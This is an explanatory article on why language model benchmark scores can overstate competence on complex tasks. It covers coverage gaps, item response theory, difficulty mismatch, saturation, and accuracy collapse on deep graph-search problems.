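# Benchmark scores that overstate model competence on complex tasks

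## What does it mean for a benchmark score to overstate competence?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large amount of text to respond to requests in writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers, customers and regulators compare models mainly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is its average result over the items, usually the percentage it solves. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems, is a typical example. The model reads a short problem and answers with a number, which counts as correct only if it matches the answer key.

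People usually use a benchmark to draw a conclusion about a wider set of tasks, the target tasks. They infer from "the model solves 90% of these items" that "the model can do this kind of task". The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

A model could score 98% on a multiplication test in which no number is longer than three digits and still get nearly every product of two eight-digit numbers wrong. The test has no eight-digit items, so those failures would not lower the score. It is fair to conclude from the score that the model can multiply numbers of up to three digits, but saying simply that it "can multiply" overstates its competence. The test has a coverage gap, meaning a range of difficulty or complexity in which it has no items.

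The narrower reading has firm statistical support. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should be expected to score about 95% on another sample from the same distribution. This reasoning does not extend to other tasks. NIST, the US standards institute, has developed statistical models to estimate "generalized accuracy", rather than accuracy on a benchmark's particular questions, and tested them on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks. Such methods can show how much a score might change with a new sample of similar questions, but they provide no evidence about eight-digit products when every question in the data has three digits or fewer.

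Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports a claim about the ability the test's designers had in mind. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, requires that the ability exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. The multiplication test meets this standard for short numbers but not for long ones, because two models that differ only in eight-digit multiplication get the same score.

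### Complexity and difficulty

"Harder" can mean two things. Complexity is a property of the task itself that one can count without running any model. The usual measures are:

- steps: adding ten numbers takes nine additions, and adding two takes one;
- branches: a tax question with three yes-or-no conditions has up to eight paths to an answer;
- simultaneous constraints: a seating plan has to respect four family feuds at once instead of one;
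- input length: the date that answers the question sits somewhere in a 200-page contract instead of in a single paragraph.

Difficulty is how hard an item proves for the models tested, and one can estimate it only from their results. The standard tool is item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates model ability and item difficulty together from right and wrong answers. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model *j* an ability θ<sub>j</sub> and each item *i* a difficulty β<sub>i</sub>, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

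P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and a model two units above it succeeds about 88% of the time. The fitting procedure estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the whole table of results.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated the difficulty of items in six benchmarks from the answers of more than 4,000 models on each, then checked whether countable properties of the items tracked those estimates. They did so only in some cases. On GSM8K, the number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty, where 1 would mean identical orderings and 0 no relation. On MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, the correlation was −0.08. Answer length had a correlation with difficulty of 0.56 on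 MATH and −0.28 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. Human ratings are not much better predictors. *RIDE* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.34 between human ratings of mathematics problems and their difficulty for models.

A benchmark full of difficult items may still contain no complex ones. Models may all fail a one-step question about an obscure fact, yet all correctly add forty single-digit numbers. On some benchmarks, the number of steps may explain little about difficulty because the items vary little in steps, which would itself be a coverage gap. In some collections, longer items do tend to be harder. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models failed more often as mathematics problems and their reference solutions grew longer, although every problem fitted comfortably within the models' input limits. The paper raises the question of whether length causes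 the failures or merely accompanies deeper mathematics, which the correlation cannot settle.

### Where a model's abilities come from

A model's training distribution is the mix of examples its developers trained it on. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples that include the desired answer, and it learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward, such as writing code that passes its tests. Reasoning models are language models that have learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The harness also affects scores, because a multiplication test measures something different when the model has a calculator.

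A model can do well on items that resemble its training data by using a method that works nowhere else. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) describes an experiment with BERT, an early and small language model, on logical deduction puzzles. BERT was nearly perfect on test puzzles that the researchers had sampled in the same way as the training puzzles. When they sampled test puzzles from the same space by a slightly different procedure, accuracy dropped sharply, close to the level of guessing on the more difficult puzzles, even though people could not have told the two sets apart. The original sampling had left statistical patterns in the puzzles, and BERT had learned to use those patterns instead of the logic. The experiment shows that a model can score highly without learning to do the deduction, but it gives little evidence about how often this happens in models thousands of times larger.

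### Why an exam tells more about a person

People often draw broad conclusions from short exams, and there is evidence that this is justified for human candidates. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, linked doctors' scores on the US medical licensing exam to the records of 150,907 patients in Pennsylvania hospitals. After adjusting for factors including the patients' condition, age and other illnesses, they found that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital. The effect is small, with a confidence interval of 1% to 11%, and some of the researchers work for the exam's owner. Still, treating a patient with heart failure is very different from answering written questions, and the exam scores predicted something about it.

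Mancoridis and colleagues propose that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless conceivable ways, and do so consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner therefore needs only a few well-chosen questions, which they call a keystone set. Formally, let F<sub>h</sub> be the set of interpretations of a concept that people hold, and let f* be the correct one. A set of questions is a keystone if f* is the only member of F<sub>h</sub> that yields correct answers to all of them. A child who reliably multiplies three-digit numbers has almost certainly learned the procedure, which also works for eight digits.

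Giving a model the same exam assumes that models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. If a model can hold an interpretation outside F<sub>h</sub>, it can answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. To test this, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, the models failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, while guessing would be wrong half the time. The paper assumes that a person who can define a concept can apply it. That overstates how reliable people are, but they could make many mistakes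 and still fail less than 40% of the time.

In medicine, the two kinds of evidence can differ widely. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam. In *Performance of DeepSeek-R1, ChatGPT (GPT-o3-mini), and Gemini 2.0 Flash*, three chatbots scored 93% to 96% on German medical questions that students had answered correctly only 35% of the time. Scores like these would be strong evidence of medical competence in a human candidate.

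Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested that reading by altering the answer options. They took 68 multiple-choice questions, replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and had a clinician confirm that this was now the correct answer. All six models did worse. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84%, and the non-reasoning model Llama 3.3 fell from 81% to 43%. The medicine in the questions stayed the same, but the task changed somewhat, because a model now had to reject every listed answer with confidence instead of recognizing a good one. Some of the fall probably reflects this awkward format, and nobody tested doctors on the altered questions for comparison. The two reasoning models lost least, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

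In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) compare giving human tests to AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They require measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the underlying trait should have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Without checking for this, testers cannot assume that a score of 95% means the same for a model as for a student. People often assume this anyway. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing one answer from a model and guessing where else it would succeed. The guesses followed consistent patterns that the models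 did not match. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose to give them.

### How well benchmarks support the conclusions

The largest review of benchmark design suggests that many designers do not routinely check what their scores predict. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts read 445 articles that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, which may limit how well their scores predict performance in actual work.

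A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible ones. Of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed, 12.3% consisted entirely of data chosen because it was readily available, and another 27.0% relied partly on such convenience sampling. One example in the review is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions unintentionally leaves out problems with larger numbers, where the review notes that models struggle, so it will not predict performance on them.

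Two reviewers who read the same article for the review agreed only moderately well, and the review left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Its description of the field does not seem out of date, though. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

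Fodor goes further and argues that benchmark scores are unsuitable as a measure of general ability, for three reasons. Developers aim at benchmarks, so scores rise faster than abilities. Few benchmark designers show that a high score predicts anything useful. And models often solve simple logical and mathematical problems but fail on more complex ones made of the same basic steps, a pattern the following sections examine. Fodor also doubted that reasoning models, then a few months old, would change much. That doubt looks weaker now that those models have improved enormously, but the objection to inferring general ability from scores does not depend on it.

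A benchmark score does carry some information beyond the benchmark's own items. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that "reasoning" benchmarks ranked models about as similarly to "knowledge" benchmarks as to one another. This makes reasoning hard to measure separately, but it also means that a model that leads on one capability test will probably lead on the next. However, this information is only about rank. The better of two models at three-digit multiplication may also be the better at eight digits while getting most of the eight-digit products wrong. And if ten benchmarks all lack complex items, we can't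 detect that from how well their scores agree.

### Leaked items, faulty scoring and scores that are too low

Missing complexity is one of several reasons a score can overstate competence. When test items leak into the training data, a model can score well by recalling answers to items it would otherwise fail. When the answer key is wrong or an automatic grader accepts bad answers, the model earns points for items it did not solve.

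The causes call for different checks. Fresh items of the same complexity expose a leak. Fodor cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics was 65% on fixed public questions and 26% on newly generated ones. But fresh three-digit products would not change the multiplication score. In practice the causes are often hard to separate. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, looked at 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Such benchmarks are close to saturation, where the best models all score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. When a harder benchmark of the same type replaced an old one, scores often dropped, and Deveci and Ataman could not tell whether the cause was greater difficulty or earlier leaks.

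Scores can also be too low. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confuses her. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that have not been trained to follow instructions, which may assign the higher probability to the correct answer but be unable to give it in the required format. Desai and colleagues ran into this problem too. On ten benchmarks, their ranking of models agreed fairly well with an earlier study's, with a mean correlation of 0.74. On four others, where a model had to write its answer freely and match a label exactly, the correlation was 0.25, probably because the earlier study had shown the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues had not. A coverage gap can also make a score too low. A multiplication test that uses only twenty-digit numbers might give a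 score of zero to a model that never makes a mistake with five-digit ones.

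## How can a benchmark miss failures on harder tasks?

A test that contains only short multiplications can't detect failures on long ones. Most real benchmarks are less extreme. They hold a few hard items among many easy ones, or they cover most levels of difficulty and skip some. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe these cases with one piece of mathematics. Let z be the difficulty of an item, on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and let s(z) be a model's expected accuracy on items of that difficulty. If a benchmark has n items with difficulties z<sub>1</sub>, …, z<sub>n</sub>, the model's score is

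S<sub>B</sub> = (1/n) · [s(z<sub>1</sub>) + s(z<sub>2</sub>) + … + s(z<sub>n</sub>)].

A benchmark score depends on the model's success rate at each difficulty, s(z), and on the difficulties of the benchmark's items. A score of 80% could come from a model that solves 80% of the items at every difficulty, or from one that solves all of the easiest 80% and none of the rest.

The published score averages the accuracy curve s(z) over the benchmark's own mix of difficulties, ν. Someone interested in particular target tasks needs the average over those tasks instead, S<sub>μ</sub> = ∫ s(z) dμ(z), where μ describes how common each difficulty is among them. The two averages can differ when the mixes differ and the curve is not flat.

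### Where the difficulties come from

This description requires a difficulty for every item. Sun and colleagues estimate the difficulties with the Rasch model, the one-parameter version of item response theory. It assumes that a model's chance of solving an item depends only on the model's ability minus the item's difficulty, θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>. For example, the accuracy curve of a model with ability 2 passes through 88% at difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 2 and 12% at difficulty 4.

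For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 language models ranging in size from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and gave each model 4 to 32 attempts at every item. For benchmarks in which a model uses tools over many steps, they used published results for 15 to 66 commercial models. They then estimated the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together.

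The share of failed attempts would be a simpler measure of difficulty. When every model attempts every item equally often, the one-parameter model ranks the items in the same order as their failure rates. Fitting it also estimates how far apart the items are in difficulty, and the results below depend on those distances. *EIP* (2026) offers an alternative that passes scores back and forth between items and models, raising an item's difficulty when a model fails it and a model's score when it solves an item.

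*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the common extensions of the formula. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination value, a<sub>i</sub>, that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and replaces θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub> with a<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>i</sub>). The three-parameter model adds a minimum probability of a correct answer to account for guessing, which would be 25% on a question with four options. Sun and colleagues included this minimum for multiple-choice benchmarks but left out discrimination, because a standard criterion that penalizes extra parameters favored the simpler model on 21 of 25 benchmarks. Their difficulty estimates look stable, since when they removed any one of the 12 models and fitted again, the new estimates had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the old ones.

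A more serious limitation is that both the one- and two-parameter models put all language models in a single order, so the one with the higher ability has the better predicted chance on every item. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two variants of Llama 3 differed by only 7 correct answers out of 5,761, yet one was better at ordering adjectives and the other at logical deduction. Luo and colleagues handle this by placing models and items on a map and lowering the predicted chance of success as the distance between them grows. Sun and colleagues tried models with two and three dimensions of ability but could not get stable estimates from their data. Their difficulty estimates therefore lie on a single scale, which can't show that a benchmark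 lacks a whole kind of task.

### Too few hard items

Suppose models A and B both solve 95% of easy items, but A solves 70% of hard items and B solves 30%. The benchmark is 90% easy items, while 70% of the target tasks are hard.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Benchmark score (10% hard) | Accuracy on target tasks (70% hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Model B | 95% | 30% | 88.5% | 49.5% |

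Model A's score, for example, is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5. The models look similar on the benchmark, where they are 4 points apart, but they are 28 points apart on the target tasks, where model B fails more often than it succeeds. The benchmark overstates performance on the target tasks by 15 points for A and 39 points for B.

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how large this kind of error can get. It uses the Wasserstein distance, W<sub>1</sub>(ν, μ), which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. If each mix of difficulties were a heap of sand along the scale, W<sub>1</sub> would be the least total of sand moved times distance moved that reshapes the benchmark's heap into the target's. Let Δ(z) be the difference in accuracy between two models at difficulty z, and suppose it never changes by more than L per unit of difficulty. Let D<sub>B</sub> be one model's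 lead on the benchmark and D<sub>μ</sub> its lead on the target tasks. Then

|D<sub>B</sub> − D<sub>μ</sub>| ≤ L · W<sub>1</sub>(ν, μ).

Moving a grain of sand by a distance d changes its contribution to the lead by at most L · d. Adding up these changes over all grains gives the bound. If the true lead is larger than L · W<sub>1</sub>, the benchmark must rank the two models correctly.

In the example, if the easy items are at 0.2 on the scale and the hard ones at 0.8, turning the benchmark's mix into the target's means moving 60% of the items by 0.6, so W<sub>1</sub> = 0.36. The difference between the models grows from 0 to 0.40 over that distance, so L is about 0.67 if it grows evenly. The product is 0.24, which is exactly the 24 points by which the true lead exceeds the lead on the benchmark. The same argument works for a single model's curve. Model B's accuracy falls by 0.65 over a distance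 of 0.6, and multiplying that slope by 0.36 gives the 39 points of overstatement.

The bound is hard to use in practice because nobody knows L in advance. If accuracy collapses suddenly at some difficulty, L is very large and the bound permits almost any error. Measuring L would take many items in the region where the benchmark has few. Rerunning the benchmark doesn't help either. A finite-sample version of the theorem adds an error term for random noise, which shrinks with more attempts, but the L · W<sub>1</sub> term stays the same.

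SWE-bench Verified can miss failures on longer tasks because it contains few of them. It consists of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) report that annotators thought an experienced engineer would need under 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks, 15 minutes to an hour for 52%, one to four hours for 8%, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Brand and Denain trace the shortage of long tasks to the selection process. The designers kept only code changes that also changed the project's tests, which favors small, isolated fixes, and annotators threw out issues without a clear scope. The time estimates are rough. When the evaluation group METR timed engineers on four of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, they took between 8 and 84 minutes.

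Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard gives Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash the same score, 79.6%. On the 42 tasks of one to four hours, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 76% and Gemini 3.6 Flash 50%. Gemini offset this by scoring two or three points higher on the short tasks, which are much more numerous. At the same success rates, on an even mix of tasks taking 15 minutes to an hour and tasks taking one to four hours, Claude would score 76.5% and Gemini 64.5%. This pair was hand-picked from 88 entries, and 42 tasks is a small sample, so the real gap on long tasks may be smaller than 26 points.

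When nobody has specified the target tasks, Sun and colleagues compare a benchmark with an even spread of difficulties. They prove that this is the only weighting under which a given average lead always counts in full, wherever on the difficulty scale it lies. That makes it a neutral default, though they don't claim that real work is spread evenly. Ten of their 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of at least 0.10, meaning that items would have to move by an average of at least 10% of the scale to match an even spread. ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, had the largest mismatch at 0.178, and the medical benchmark MedQA had 0.157. A large mismatch could reflect either too many hard items or too many easy ones, because the measure doesn't include direction.

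The weighting can also affect rankings. The ranking of the 12 models on Minerva-Math, a set of mathematics problems, had a correlation of only 0.60 with their ranking on seven other mathematics benchmarks. The correlation rose to 0.79 after Sun and colleagues dropped items until the remaining difficulties were spread almost evenly, compared with 0.65 when the same number were dropped at random. Across all eight mathematics benchmarks, the average correlation rose only from 0.89 to 0.93, because most of them already agreed well. With so few models, a few changes in rank can shift these figures considerably.

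### Stretches of difficulty with no items

Let G be the length of a benchmark's largest coverage gap, the longest empty stretch between 0 and 1. Sun and colleagues consider a model that has improved by at least some amount *a* throughout a stretch of width *w*. If *w* is no larger than G, no statistical test can guarantee a better chance of detecting the improvement than its false-alarm rate, even with unlimited reruns of the items. If *w* is larger than G, a test can detect the improvement almost certainly with enough reruns.

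To prove this, suppose a model has accuracy *c* at every difficulty, and an improved version has accuracy *c* + *a* inside the empty stretch and *c* everywhere else. Both versions succeed with probability *c* on every item in the benchmark, so rerunning it a thousand times would measure *c* more precisely but not distinguish the versions. When *w* is larger than G, any stretch of that width must contain at least one item, and repeated attempts at that item eventually reveal the change. But the evaluator has to check items individually, because a 30-point improvement on one item out of 500 raises the overall score by just 0.06 points.

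Sun and colleagues worry mainly that developers monitoring a model during training will miss real progress. But the proof also works with *c* − *a* in place of *c* + *a*, so a coverage gap can hide a deficit as completely as an improvement. For example, a model that solves 90% of tasks at every difficulty gets the same benchmark results as one whose accuracy drops to 10% at the difficulties the benchmark doesn't cover.

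The chance of such a dip depends on the shape of real accuracy curves, which the theorem does not constrain. If accuracy never rises with difficulty, a model that solves 92% of items just below a gap in difficulty and 88% just above it must score between those figures inside the gap. Real results follow this pattern only roughly. Sun and colleagues found that models did worse on the easier of two items in 6% of comparisons on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, and in 29% on a BIG-Bench Hard task about putting five objects in order. Some of these reversals must be noise, since each model had only four attempts per item. A deep dip between two stretches of high accuracy seems unlikely for most models, but a gap can easily hide the point where a steep fall begins.

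The largest gap was at least 0.10 in eight of the 25 benchmarks. The table shows some of those eight and some benchmarks with small gaps.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch with an even spread | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (math competition) | 40 | 0.089 | 0.217 |
| AIME24 (math competition) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, ordering five objects | 250 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
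| MATH-500 (math problems) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.027 |

HumanEval is the only benchmark with both a large mismatch and a large gap. Six of the eight benchmarks with large gaps have 50 items or fewer, and chance is enough to explain some of those gaps. Thirty items placed at random on the scale would leave a largest gap of about 0.14 on average, and the largest gaps in the three AIME benchmarks range from 0.119 to 0.179. Sun and colleagues reply, fairly, that a gap is a limitation whatever its cause. HumanEval is different because its largest gap is almost five times what 164 randomly placed items would leave.

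The smallest gaps may partly result from the way difficulty was measured. With 12 models making four attempts each, an item can have only 49 possible totals of correct answers, and the one-parameter model assigns the same difficulty to items with the same total. A perfectly even benchmark would therefore still show a gap of at least 0.02, so ZebraLogic's 0.027 is close to the minimum. The researchers also built BenchFill, a tool that writes new items to fit the larger gaps.

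### Tasks harder than the hardest item

Before calculating either measure, Sun and colleagues rescale each benchmark to its own range:

z = (β − β<sub>min</sub>) / (β<sub>max</sub> − β<sub>min</sub>).

Rescaling difficulty to run from 0 to 1 always puts a benchmark's hardest item at 1, so the scale leaves out anything harder. Suppose difficulty rises steadily with the number of digits, and one multiplication test is spread evenly from one-digit to three-digit numbers and another from one-digit to twenty-digit numbers. After rescaling, both are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so both score very well on mismatch and coverage, even though the first has no problems with four-digit numbers. These measures would not reflect the upper limit on network size in NLGraph, a benchmark of problems about networks, either.

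The rescaling causes this blind spot, and the theory would work without it. On a common scale where 0 stands for one digit and 1 for twenty, the three-digit test would end at about 0.1, and the untested range above it would count as a gap of 0.9. But a common scale requires difficulty values for the harder tasks, and item response theory can estimate those only after models have attempted them.

Missing items at the top of a benchmark's difficulty range are more dangerous than missing items in the middle, because there are no results on harder items to limit how far accuracy could fall. Suppose one model solves 95% of tasks at every difficulty, and another does the same up to the benchmark's hardest item but fails everything beyond it. The two models have the same expected result on every item, and therefore the same expected score, but their accuracy differs by 95 percentage points on every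 harder target task.

That second model is an extreme case, but the problem remains with smooth curves when a model solves nearly every item. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, all of difficulty 0. Under the one-parameter formula, a model with ability 8 fails about one item in 3,000 and has an 85% chance of a perfect score. A model with ability 16 is practically certain to get one. On tasks of difficulty 8, the first model succeeds half the time and the second almost always. A perfect score on the benchmark is consistent with both models, and with any higher ability.

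By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, and Vals AI had stopped running the benchmark on new models because it was saturated. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 solved all 42 of the one-to-four-hour tasks and all three longer ones. Models like these are accurate on tasks of every length in the benchmark, so their overall scores hide few failures on the long tasks, even though the benchmark has only a small number of them. But the scores don't show how well the models do on work that takes more than four hours. Three successes are weak evidence, because a model that solves only 37% of such tasks would get all three right about one time in twenty.

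To find out how common saturation is, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest performance the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are merely tied, perhaps at a low level, they call it stagnant. Their index compares the gap between the best score, s<sub>1</sub>, and the fifth best, s<sub>5</sub>, with the standard error (SE) of that gap:

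index = e<sup>−R²</sup>, where R = (s<sub>1</sub> − s<sub>5</sub>) / SE.

A tie gives an index of 1, and a clear lead gives a value near 0. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those reached 0.9. The index uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a high value can also mean that progress has stalled.

These counts depend heavily on how the standard error is calculated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a benchmark with n items had only √n. On the Vals AI leaderboard, the first and fifth places scored 97.0% and 95.4%. The index for that leaderboard is about 0.92 with √n and 0.17 with all 500 items. Akhtar and colleagues compared the two settings and found that the order of the benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. The survey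 is therefore more reliable on which benchmarks are more saturated than on how many are saturated.

Hiding the test items did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the benchmarks had private test sets. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, but the simple comparison by age was not statistically significant. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because more items mean a smaller standard error in the formula. Extra items can separate two models that make rare slips at different rates, even if the new items are no harder than the existing ones.

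Akhtar and colleagues point out that a benchmark may saturate because models have mastered the task, or because the benchmark lacks the depth to separate strong models. Both can be true at once, as with the three-digit multiplication test.

### Gaps in complexity

Evaluators can also plot accuracy against complexity instead of estimated difficulty. This avoids the problem of scale, because they can count a program's branches even if no model has attempted it.

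In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) sorted 300 short Python functions from five sources into three complexity bands, based mainly on the number of independent paths through the code and how deeply its loops and conditions were nested. A function counted as highly complex if it had at least seven paths or at least four levels of nesting. Two models then had to predict exactly what each function would return for a given input.

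| | Low complexity (108 functions) | Medium (120) | High (72) | All 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 52.8% | 78.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87.0% | 69.2% | 47.2% | 70.3% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2's overall accuracy of 78.3% describes only the middle of the three complexity bands well, and a different mix of functions would have produced a different figure. The mix varied widely between sources. The researchers took 206 functions from three common programming benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval, and none fell into the high band. The model was right 87% of the time on these functions. Someone who tested it only on them would not have seen that its accuracy on highly complex functions was close to 50%.

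Complexity may not explain the whole fall. All the highly complex functions came from two sources, the programming site LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard, and functions from these sources may be harder for other reasons, such as unfamiliar operations. The researchers also asked open-ended questions about 60 of the functions, such as what a certain variable was for. DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy fell less steeply on these questions, from 100% for the 20 functions in the low band to 75% for the 20 in the high band.

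The test conditions also made complex functions especially hard. Both models are old by current standards, and they were instructed to give only the final value, with no written reasoning. Tracing a nested loop without writing anything down is hard for people too. A reasoning model that can work through the code line by line would probably have a much flatter curve.

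## How far does accuracy fall beyond the range a benchmark covers?

Researchers can test models beyond a benchmark's hardest items by generating steadily more complex items of the same kind. Problems about networks suit this well, because a program can produce them at any size and check every answer. The benchmark NLGraph, for example, gives a model a list of links between numbered points, or nodes, and asks whether a path leads from one node to another. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave its hard problems to four models and also required them to write out the path. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 99% and 96%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, which are not reasoning models, scored 75% and 79%.

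### Paths through larger networks

The networks in these problems have at least 26 nodes, but so many links that a path is usually short. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore measure complexity by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs before it knows the correct first move. Their example has five one-way links: 5→4, 5→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3. The task is to get from node 5 to node 6. The first round of search reaches nodes 4 and 3, which doesn't show which way to go. The second reaches node 1 through node 4 and node 6 through node 3, so the correct first move is to node 3 and the lookahead is 2. The number of branches, B, is also 2, because two links leave node 5.

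Distance would be a worse measure than lookahead. In a chain of a thousand nodes, the goal is far away, but the start has only one possible move, so the lookahead is 1.

Lookahead can never exceed the length of the path, so the average path length puts an upper limit on the average lookahead. NLGraph's designers linked the nodes at random. In a random network of N nodes, where any two have a link with probability p, the average path length is about

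(ln N − γ) / ln(pN) + 1/2,

where γ is a constant of about 0.577. The smallest and sparsest networks NLGraph's hard set allows have N = 26 and p = 0.3, which gives 1.805. Larger or denser ones give less. A model can therefore score 99% on these problems while seldom having to look more than two moves ahead.

Rameshkumar and colleagues built the 2,220-problem Deep Reasoning Dataset to cover a wider range. Their generator creates one correct path, adds false branches of about the same length, adds other nodes that don't change the lookahead, and shuffles the node numbers. The lookahead ranges from 2 to 800 and the number of branches from 2 to 16, with ten problems for each combination.

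On these problems, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly and reached zero. GPT-4o and V3 failed at lower lookaheads than the reasoning models, whose accuracy fell at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, and at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches. The larger model o3, which the researchers could afford to run only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, scored 10% with two branches and zero with more. Ten problems per combination are enough to show roughly where accuracy collapses, but not the exact shape of the curve.

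The reasoning models rarely hit their output limits, and they wrote less as the lookahead grew, so running out of space does not explain the collapse. The researchers also tried chains of up to 1,536 nodes, in which a model only has to follow the links. Accuracy held up better than with two branches but still fell on long chains. When the prompt listed the links in the order of the path, all the models were nearly perfect.

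Rameshkumar and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is the limit, but R1's reasoning chains suggest a more specific problem with finding the next link in a long, shuffled list. They read its reasoning on 20 problems with a lookahead of at least 300 where it had wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15, R1 had left out a link it needed partway along, and in 5 it had overlooked one of the links leaving the start. After the mistake, its steps were consistent but followed the wrong branch. On another 20 problems R1 gave an incorrect path, and 16 of those paths contained an invented link. Higher lookahead also makes the list longer, with at least 200 links at a lookahead of 100 and two branches, so the experiment can't fully separate poor search from poor lookup.

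### Accuracy that levels off at chance

Rameshkumar and colleagues then turned the same networks into logic problems with invented words. A model reads facts such as "If someone is appddi, then they are moeodf". Given that Fae is inesam, it has to name the next step in proving that Fae is detmi. Each fact corresponds to one link, so the required search is the same. Accuracy collapsed at lookaheads of roughly 16 to 32, much earlier than for paths. It leveled off near 50% with two branches and 25% with four, rather than falling to zero.

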